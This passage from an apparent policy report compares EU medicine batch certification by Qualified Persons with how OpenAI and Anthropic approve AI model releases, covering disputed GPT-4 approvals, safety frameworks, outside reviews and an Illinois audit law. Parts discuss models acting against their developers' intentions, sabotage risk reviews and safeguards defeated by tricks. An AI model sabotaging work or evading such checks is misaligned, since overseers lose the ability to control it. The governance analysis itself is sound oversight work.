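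The reform appears to keep the central rule. In the negotiating text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), a QP must still certify every batch in a register, keep the register up to date and make it available to inspectors for at least five years. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reports that the final law keeps the framework agreed in the negotiations. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says the training requirements move to an annex, without "a real relief" for applicants.

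The main addition for QPs concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which small sites make or finish a medicine close to the patient. The QP at the central site would supervise these sites, audit them regularly and visit them periodically. The company would have to give her resources in proportion to the number of sites and their activity. She would still have to take more on trust, since she cannot be present at every site when it prepares a dose.

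### How an inspector can trace a batch

Government inspectors visit manufacturers, importers and the sites where QPs certify batches, according to *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017), by an inspector at the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator. To test whether the register is complete, an inspector should start from sales rather than from the register itself.

An inspector can use the company's delivery records to find out which batches were supplied. In the EU, pharmacy scans are a better source, because the people scanning have no stake in whether the QP signed. Most prescription packs there carry a unique code that includes the batch number, and pharmacies scan it before they supply the medicine. The inspector can compare every scanned batch number with the register, then choose a smaller number of batches for a full check of the manufacturing and laboratory records, perhaps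 favouring those with failed tests, process changes or a rushed delivery.

All five failures of approval can occur:

| Failure | Example | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A batch reaches pharmacies without an entry in the register | Pharmacy scans and register |
| Late | The warehouse releases a batch on Wednesday and the QP signs on Thursday | Stock log and certificate |
| Wrong person | The warehouse treats the packing site's confirmation as the final certificate | Certificate and marketing authorisation |
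| Something other than what was done | The certificate covers Germany, but the company sells the batch in Spain | Certificate and delivery records |
| False or incomplete information | Laboratory staff leave out a failed test | Batch record and raw instrument data |

Annex 16 allows a batch to travel under quarantine to another approved site before the QP certifies it. If a batch leaves a factory in Ireland on Monday and reaches a Belgian warehouse on Tuesday, and the QP certifies it on Thursday, there is a breach only if the warehouse made it available for sale before certification. The standard certificate gives the date of signature but not the time, so if certification and release happened on the same day, the inspector needs the computer logs to tell which came first.

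European inspectors grade deficiencies as critical, major or other. Major deficiencies include a failure to carry out satisfactory release procedures and a QP's failure to perform her legal duties. A deficiency is critical if it has produced a harmful medicine or creates a significant risk of one. The regulator can then suspend or revoke the manufacturer's licence, wholly or in part. *Directive 2001/83/EC* also allows a country to suspend the QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, before any finding of fault.

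No one seems to have published the share of European batches sold without valid certification, so there is no equivalent to the Inspector General's figures for the FBI's letters. Counts of deficiencies could not be used to estimate this share, because inspectors may record a faulty release procedure as one deficiency whether it affected a single batch or a year's production. Counts that combine certification failures with problems such as dirty equipment or poor training are even less informative.

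### When the certificate is in order but the medicine is not

In July 2018, European regulators recalled blood-pressure medicines whose active ingredient, valsartan, was made by the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai. The valsartan contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, which formed as a by-product after the company changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Routine tests missed the NDMA because they were not designed to detect it.

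An inspector could have traced a contaminated batch from the pharmacy to its certificate and test results and found every signature present and on time, even though the QP had certified the batch on incomplete information. It is harder to say whether she was careless. Annex 16 makes her responsible for ensuring that somebody has evaluated any change to manufacturing, but a QP in Europe would have depended on chemists elsewhere to recognise that this change could produce NDMA. The approved specification was also inadequate, and a compliance audit does not assess the specification itself.

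### Pressure from the employer

A QP usually works for the company whose medicine she can block, or under contract to it. Each day a batch spends in quarantine costs the company money, and her manager may tell her, sometimes correctly, that patients are waiting. Her employment doesn't invalidate her signature, because she is an approver and not an independent auditor, but it gives the auditor a reason to check whether she could have refused to release the batch.

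The law gives a QP some protection. Her duties apply whatever her relationship with the manufacturer, so an instruction from her manager is no excuse. Because she can lose her right to practise, she also has a strong argument for refusing. The reform strengthens that argument by applying a suspension to every manufacturing licence concerned, which matters for a contractor who works for several companies. A company that dismisses its only QP can't lawfully release anything until it has another. EU law also protects workers from retaliation if they report breaches of medicines law, although this is more useful to a QP who reports her employer than to one who refuses to release a batch and doesn't have her contract renewed.

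Professional codes protect QPs less consistently. The 2001 directive lets each country choose between a code of conduct and administrative measures. According to *New Code of Conduct for QPs developed by EQPA*, the European QP Association wrote its own code because it knew of none issued by a European authority. In Britain, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2018) states that all QPs must be subject to a professional code. A QP can show her manager a code, but she still depends on her employer for her salary.

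Companies with several QPs can also get around one QP's refusal by asking another. The register may not show this, because it is meant to record certifications, not refusals. An inspector could look for batches that stayed in quarantine unusually long and were then certified by a different QP. There may be a good reason, such as a completed investigation or a holiday, but the file should contain it. The inspector could also check how many batches each QP certified in a day, since a QP who signed sixty in an afternoon probably didn't read much of the documentation.

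### How an AI model compares with a batch

Like a batch of medicine, an AI model is a discrete object that a company can release on a particular date with a responsible person's approval. A model is easier to identify in one respect, because it is a computer file. An auditor can calculate a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, to check that the company released the same file it tested. All copies of the file are identical, whereas tablets in a batch can vary, so a medicine manufacturer has to test samples and assume they represent the rest.

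But the public rarely uses the model file alone. The developer adds instructions, filters and connections to other software, and can change them after release without altering the model. A certificate that identified only the file would not cover those changes. The release date can also be ambiguous if staff or selected partners get the model weeks before the public.

The biggest difference is that AI models have no agreed specification. A QP checks a batch against limits that a regulator had already accepted. AI developers have mostly written their own limits and can revise them. A new model is also closer to a new medicine than to a new batch of an existing one, because its capabilities may differ from those of any earlier model. Its approver therefore has to judge whether the risks are acceptable, which for a medicine is the regulator's job.

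Tests for dangerous capabilities are also less repeatable than tests of medicines. Two competent laboratories that measure the active ingredient in the same batch should get nearly the same result, but two teams testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon may get very different results, depending on how they word the questions, what tools they give the model and how long they try. Keeping the exact prompts, settings and outputs would let an auditor repeat a test, but a repeatable test can still miss a dangerous capability, much as the valsartan tests missed NDMA.

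Annex 16 is partly meant to make the records and the QPs involved easy to identify if a company has to recall a batch. Whether a developer can recall a model depends on how it released it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, faster than any manufacturer can retrieve tablets from pharmacies. If it has published the file for download, it cannot retrieve the copies. A late signature on such a release is therefore more serious than one on a batch still in the warehouse, because the approver may find a problem after people have downloaded the model.

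## OpenAI: the Deployment Safety Board and the release of GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set up a joint committee called the Deployment Safety Board to review new AI models before release. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was building the models into its own products, so both companies could release them to the public.

The safety board was a committee, so this case tests whether the companies got a required approval, not whether a sole approver gave it. (The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and briefly did so in November 2023.)

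Neither company seems to have published the safety board's rules. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists and from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to *Highlights musk v altman openai*, these included parts of depositions that Altman and several of his critics gave in 2025.

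Many of these people have a stake. Musk owns a competing AI company. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the directors who dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. The trial was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the lawyers did not need to review the safety board's decisions release by release, as an auditor would.

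### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by Windows Central. An employee told one of OpenAI's independent directors about the test after a directors' meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

If this account is right, the approval was missing. But an auditor would still have to find out whether the rule covered a limited test. Engineers may see a trial with some users in one country as an experiment, even though those users already have access to the model. There were arguably two releases, one when OpenAI gave Microsoft the model and another when Microsoft showed it to the public. The accusation concerns the second, which was carried out by Microsoft, not OpenAI.

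Altman's part is less clear, because his presence at the meeting doesn't prove that he knew about the test or knew that the safety board had not approved it. Emails between the two companies would be much better evidence on both points than anyone's memory of the meeting.

The test came up again at the trial. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news and data site, reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, stressed the need to set strong precedents, with safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". According to the same report, the model posed no major risk. That affects how much harm the test could have done, but it doesn't excuse Microsoft for skipping the review, because the safety board was supposed to decide whether a model was too risky to release.

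An auditor who checked for completeness by starting from OpenAI's product launches would have missed the test in India. To find it, the auditor would have needed OpenAI's record of every model it gave Microsoft, and Microsoft's logs of which model answered its users on each date. An auditor hired only by OpenAI might have had no right to see Microsoft's logs.

### Three enhancements and one approval

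In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, asked to see the approvals and learned that the safety board had approved only one. The story comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarised the book in 2025.

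Toner in effect ran a completeness test on the three features. If she had asked only whether approval papers existed, she would have seen a genuine one. If she had checked one feature at random, she would have had a one in three chance of picking the approved one and missing the problem. Checking any two would have shown that at least one lacked approval.

Even so, her discovery doesn't show that OpenAI broke the rule. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Microsoft gave some users access to the model before then, but those versions may not have included the other two enhancements, so the safety board may still have had time to review those enhancements. To find a breach, an auditor would need to know when each enhancement first reached users and when, if ever, it was approved.

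Toner found that the directors had received false information about approvals. This does not quite fit any of the five failures of approval, because the false information went to the people overseeing the process rather than to the safety board, which had to approve the features. It is still serious, because directors who think the safety board has already approved a feature have little reason to ask about it.

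Altman may have known that his statement was false, repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken a favourable discussion in the safety board for an approval. An auditor could look at what he had received before the meeting. Even without deciding whether he had lied, the auditor could report that two of the three approvals did not exist.

### The exemption from review

The third dispute is about whether a model needed the safety board's approval. In a deposition played at the trial in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

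Hagey's book identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, and reports that the company's top lawyer denied having said this. His denial is stronger evidence than Murati's disbelief, because he was in a position to know what his department had advised. Still, another lawyer might have given the advice, or Altman might have misunderstood a remark about a narrower legal question as covering the whole review.

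Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* also quotes Murati as worrying that Altman told different people opposite things. This may explain why she didn't believe him, but it is weak evidence about what the lawyers had told him on this occasion.

An auditor should treat a claimed exemption much like a claimed delegation of presidential authority and ask for the document, then check whether the legal department had any power to grant one. If the rule gave it none, releasing the model without review was a breach even if the legal department had agreed. The safety board's minutes would show whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo in the end. If it did, Altman's statement to Murati caused no breach, whatever his reasons for making it.

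### Altman's and OpenAI's replies

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility at the trial. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. OpenAI has treated the lawsuit as sour grapes.

None of the three accounts came from Musk. He has a motive, since a win could hold back a competitor, but that motive is not evidence of whether a particular approval existed. Murati's interest in the matter is a better reason for caution, although she testified under penalty of perjury about a conversation she took part in.

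Microsoft's position differs from Altman's because only the Indian test concerns Microsoft's own conduct. The company could argue that a small trial fell outside the safety board's remit. The strength of that argument depends on the wording of the rule and on what Microsoft had submitted for review before. If it had asked for approval of similar tests, it would have difficulty arguing that this one didn't need approval.

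### How the disputes came to light

| Event | How someone found out | Later public account |
|---|---|---|
| Test in India, 2022 | An employee's remark to a director | Trial testimony in 2026, more than three years later |
| Three enhancements, winter 2022 | Toner's request for documents | Hagey's book in 2025, about two years later |
| Claimed legal exemption, 2023 | Murati doubted Altman's statement, and the top lawyer denied it | Hagey's book in 2025 and Murati's testimony in 2026, about two and a half years later |

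People inside the company learned of all three by November 2023, but outsiders learned of them much later. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner gave her first extensive public account in May 2024, when she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. No routine audit found any of the three problems. If the employee had gone straight home after work, or Toner had taken Altman's word, the directors might not have found out about the first two.

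This makes it important that staff feel free to talk to directors and others with oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. They wrote to the directors' Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, saying that the way the company had handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

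The three have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and the dispute isn't about whether OpenAI approved a release properly. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, a future director would be less likely to hear about something like the test in India. An auditor can rely more on records that nobody has to volunteer, such as server logs, because frightened staff may tell him nothing either, however many he interviews.

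### The 2024 legal review

After Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events around his dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with directors and executives, and examined 30,000 documents. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, which attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous directors. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

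The summary also stated that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This seems to conflict with CryptoRank's report that the test in India was one of the red flags that led them to dismiss him. But the two accounts can both be true, because the directors may have thought GPT-4 was safe enough and still have objected to learning from an employee that Microsoft had tested it without approval.

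The review investigated why the directors dismissed Altman and whether they had acted properly. It was not a compliance audit of the safety board, and the published summary contains no list of releases with their approvals. The lawyers may well have seen the relevant minutes among the 30,000 documents. If so, they could have compiled such a list, but the summary doesn't show whether anyone did.

### The current rule

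OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023, a month after the dismissal. That version created the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

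A release under this framework goes through four stages:

1. Staff test what the model can do and write reports on its capabilities and safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. An appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive or a person he designates.
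4. The directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the directors can reverse it.

This is much closer to a sole-authority rule than the Deployment Safety Board was. Since the chief executive may overrule the advisory group, he can release a model against its advice without breaking the rule. The auditor would need to see his decision, or the designated person's decision and the document that designated them. The auditor would also need to know what the advisory group told the decision-maker, because an approval given on an incomplete report is one of the five failures.

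The directors' power to reverse a decision is useful only if they hear about the decision in time, especially if people can download the model. The three disputes are also a reason for directors to get the advisory group's recommendation directly, instead of relying on the chief executive's description.

The 2025 version also loosened the rule. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. An approval under this exception would depend partly on a claim about another company's model, so an auditor would have to check what OpenAI knew about that model on the day of the decision.

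### Two clauses that an auditor would have to interpret

Some of the framework's requirements apply only above a certain level of capability. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before the company uses such a model internally on a large scale, the framework requires safeguards against the risk of misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions.

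It is unclear whether this requirement applies to every model at the High level. The framework's description of the risk refers to models that combine cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI could therefore argue that a model without that autonomy doesn't need the safeguards. The requirement itself contains no such condition, so applying it to every High model fits the text better, but the narrower reading isn't absurd.

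The auditor should ask for evidence of how OpenAI understood the clause before the release. If the advisory group recorded the narrower reading and its reasons beforehand, the auditor can report a disagreement about the rule. If the narrower reading first appears after someone complains, it looks more like the FBI lawyers' late justification for the exigent letters. The auditor should also report what would follow under each reading, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

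At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, the company said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached this level in cybersecurity. It had paused a significant number of research workloads related to Astra or to cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

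Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on the order of events. An auditor would need to know when the duty to halt began, when the company specified the Critical standard, and what work on Astra continued in between. The pause is evidence that OpenAI took the threshold seriously, but it covered "a significant number" of workloads rather than all of them. The auditor would have to start from a list of every job that used the model, most likely taken from the company's computing cluster records.

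The date when the duty to halt began is open to argument. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. The duty began by August if OpenAI applied that practice to Astra, but may have begun only when OpenAI made the designation if it waited for positive evidence.

### Who checks OpenAI's compliance

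The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The company commits to ongoing internal legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management follows the framework, but doesn't promise to publish the results. It also promises to assess the framework at least once a year, mainly to check whether it is adequate and up to date. A new Illinois law separately addresses outside compliance audits.

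The same document requires OpenAI to keep a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. An auditor could compare it with the test results available at the time and check whether any of those conditions occurred after release.

An auditor would also have to know which rule applied on which date. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November. The date can decide the result, since releasing a model that OpenAI judged above medium risk would have broken the rule in March 2025 but might have complied in May, if the safeguards were good enough.

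## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and reviews of compliance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version, and five of those versions dated from that year. As with OpenAI's framework, an auditor has to match each model release to the version in force that day. For instance, a model released on 30 April 2026 falls under version 3.2, which took effect the day before.

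### Who approves a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied from May 2025 until February 2026. Under it, staff first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested fully. If it was, they tested it and wrote a Capability Report, in which they had to argue that the model was still well short of certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. If they couldn't make that case, the company needed stronger safeguards and a second report showing that those safeguards worked.

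The reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy. These two made "the ultimate determination" and decided any questions about release. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision "before moving forward" with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy. The board and the Trust had no vote, so releasing a model over their objections would not have broken the rule, though releasing it without telling them would have.

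Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, replaces these reports with a Risk Report that covers many models at once and appears every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer approve the report and "any downstream deployment or development plans", then tell the board and the Trust.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. This exception gives them a veto, but its scope depends on what counts as a major role. The chief executive and the officer have the final say on the report's contents, so they could avoid the veto by giving the argument less prominence. An auditor would have to compare the report with earlier drafts and internal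 messages to see how much the argument influenced the decision.

| Decision | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk assessment is good enough | Chief executive and officer, jointly | Chief executive and officer, jointly |
| Going ahead mainly because others pose the same risk | Board, by changing the policy | Board and Trust must also approve |
| "Relevant" deployment decisions | Officer approves | Officer approves |
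| Informing the board and the Trust | Before release | Promptly after approval of the Risk Report |
| Changing the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust |

The rule in the third row is the closest Anthropic comes to sole authority. In both versions, it makes the officer responsible for approving "relevant" deployment decisions, but it does not define "relevant" or mention the chief executive. These omissions matter more under version 3.4, because not every release comes with a Risk Report. If Anthropic releases a model between reports, the approval might be the officer's signature on that release or a plan that both approvers accepted months earlier. An auditor should ask for both documents and check that any earlier plan covered the model.

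Neither version has a rule for when the two approvers disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which should make a bad approval less likely. But the earlier calculation for two managers assumed that they judged independently, and an officer who is an employee may find it hard to refuse the chief executive. The policy doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the officer.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of version 2.0, says the procedure for release decisions "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide" (the RSO is the Responsible Scaling Officer). It suggests strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach.

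The approvers also interpret the rule, and their interpretation could decide an audit. Under version 2.2, the officer or the chief executive resolved unintended ambiguities, and version 3.4 still leaves judgment calls to the officer. gentic.news, an AI news site, described a dispute over whether Anthropic had violated its policy, which depended partly on the meaning of "public deployment". If the policy gives the officer the power to interpret it, an auditor can't simply overrule his reading but can check whether he adopted it before the release, as with OpenAI's unclear clauses.

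### The 2024 self-review

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it also disclosed four areas in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of version 1.0's requirements. The findings remain on the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy.

| Shortfall | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended | It clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
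| It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment | It removed the ambiguity |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | It began tracking these gaps systematically |
| Staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy | It replaced the margin with informal forecasts |

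Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. That seems right for the three-day delay, which the company said had also produced better tests.

The third shortfall is more worrying. The missing techniques included asking a model to reason step by step, and giving it several attempts and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure. But someone who can try ten times and recognise a correct answer will succeed about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$). Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and it disclosed the gaps in its internal Capability Report. If the approvers saw that disclosure before they decided, they at least knew that the tests were weak.

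None of the four is a missing, late or unauthorised approval. The published findings are about how staff tested the models, and they do not list which approval each release received. Every release may have had the right approval, but the self-review is not evidence that it did. Anthropic also chose what to examine and judged how serious its findings were. It deserves some credit for its candour, since outsiders would probably never have learned about the three days otherwise.

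### Answering a breach by loosening the rule

Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. It said the three-month interval had forced teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. On the safety margin, it said it could not use its techniques to predict confidently how far a model was from a dangerous level.

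Dropping a requirement that nobody knows how to meet is hard to object to, since keeping it would have led to either constant breaches or made-up numbers. The longer interval is more debatable. Anthropic overran the old one by three days, or about 3%, and then doubled it to six months, when a week's grace would have covered the delay. But the company's argument about quality doesn't depend on that delay. Whether six months is too long is a question for an adequacy review, because the answer depends on how fast models improve.

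The rule change makes compliance figures from before and after it no longer comparable. Evaluations that took three months and three days broke the old rule but would meet the new one with almost three months to spare. If Anthropic reported no late evaluations the next year, the improvement might come entirely from the rule change. The auditor should judge each year by the rule then in force, and also report whether the later year's evaluations would have met the earlier rule.

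In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule, especially when an event is about to trigger it, and thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count.

Anthropic changes its policy openly. It needs its board's approval and publishes a record of the differences, whereas the crews on Piper Alpha stopped following the permit procedure without formally changing it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who are themselves bound by the policy, propose the changes.

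A company can also loosen a rule before anyone breaks it, which leaves no breach to disclose. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process a model's files. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main threat involved many people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats its safeguards than through theft. That may be a good argument, but an auditor should record the dates, because a report of full compliance with version 2.2 would otherwise not show the change.

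The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. As with OpenAI's 2025 revision, whether a release was a breach may therefore depend on its date.

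### The annual compliance review

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised a review close to the audit described in this report. About once a year, it would commission a third party to assess whether it had followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review would not cover "substantive outcomes", such as whether a release was wise. Anthropic expected to revise the list of commitments over time, since nobody had done such a review for a policy of this kind.

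The commitment appears to date from version 2.0, so the first review would have been due around October 2025. Anthropic does not seem to have published one. Its change log from October 2024 to May 2026 lists none, though it includes even minor style edits. Anthropic may still have complied, because it promised to commission a review but not to publish it. But if nobody had started a review by May 2026, 19 months after version 2.0, it would be hard to call the practice "approximately annual". Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the reviewer's name and the report's date.

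Version 3.4 keeps the promise in almost the same words and still doesn't list the main commitments. If the company chooses what goes on the list, it can leave out the commitments it is most likely to have broken. The policy also has no rules on who may carry out the compliance review. The reviewer could be a firm that the chief executive selected and that hopes to keep the company as a client, so it would lack the independence an audit requires.

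### External reviews of the Risk Reports

Version 3 introduced a different kind of outside review from the annual one. External reviewers read a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of its evidence and reasoning. They also comment on whether the company redacted too much. This is closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance audit.

Anthropic has much stricter rules for choosing these reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice, and reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. The company may still pay them, but it should avoid teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These rules do much to make reviewers independent, and Anthropic could apply them to the compliance review with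 little rewriting.

The external reviewers' opinion is only advisory, and it normally comes after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs.

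Anthropic must get a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that the company considers able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. In July 2026, version 3.4 revised the definition of that ability, which also affects when a review is compulsory. Under the new definition, a model does not qualify if overall AI progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. Since April, however, the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the report published in August 2026.

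METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has completed three relevant reviews. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For the second, METR (2026) examined an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote both reports before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

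The third review covered the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that a model could automate research and development. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The section had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

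METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. The error is small but matters to a compliance audit, because the chief executive and the officer presumably approved a report that contained it. Anthropic planned to correct the public version, and METR wrote an updated review to match but recommended that readers use the original. An auditor should also use the original, since a later correction doesn't change what the approvers were given.

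An auditor can use the Risk Reports to find breaches, because Anthropic must describe noteworthy departures from the protections it previously reported. The August 2026 report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was not necessarily a breach, because the policy lets Anthropic exempt trusted users from some filters. An auditor would need to find out who approved the exemption and whether they had agreed to its scale. To test for completeness, the auditor would start from the log of unfiltered traffic.

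### The noncompliance channel

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, says that the reporting channel covers only this policy and that outside research partners also seem able to use it. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they are about the officer.

The officer is not independent by the definition used for auditors. He approves releases, so someone who reports an improper release may be reporting it to the person who approved it. The president is a better recipient for complaints about the officer, but she is a senior executive, and her brother, chief executive Dario Amodei, is the other approver. A non-executive director would be more independent than the officer or the president.

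The 2026 versions improved the reporting channel somewhat. In February Anthropic added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Version 3.4 guarantees a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. No equivalent rule covers reports about the chief executive, even though he shares the decision.

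The board now receives quarterly updates on all internal reports of possible breaches, including those the company did not substantiate, so directors can question why a complaint was dismissed. But the company still investigates itself, and the public may learn less than before. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to release information about these reports periodically. Version 3.4 says only that the company "may" give public notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

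The channel also depends on employees knowing enough to recognise a breach. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held its regular clearance. It now requires Anthropic to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. But if a redacted passage misled the approvers, an employee who knows the facts may never see the error.

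## Illinois: the first US law to require annual audits of AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic can still choose whether to have an outsider check that they followed their own rules. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to have this check every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

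Some companies that will have to pay for the audits supported the bill. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit clause.

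### Who needs an audit, and when

The audit clause covers "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Mondaq interprets the law as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in Illinois, even if the developer has no office there. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

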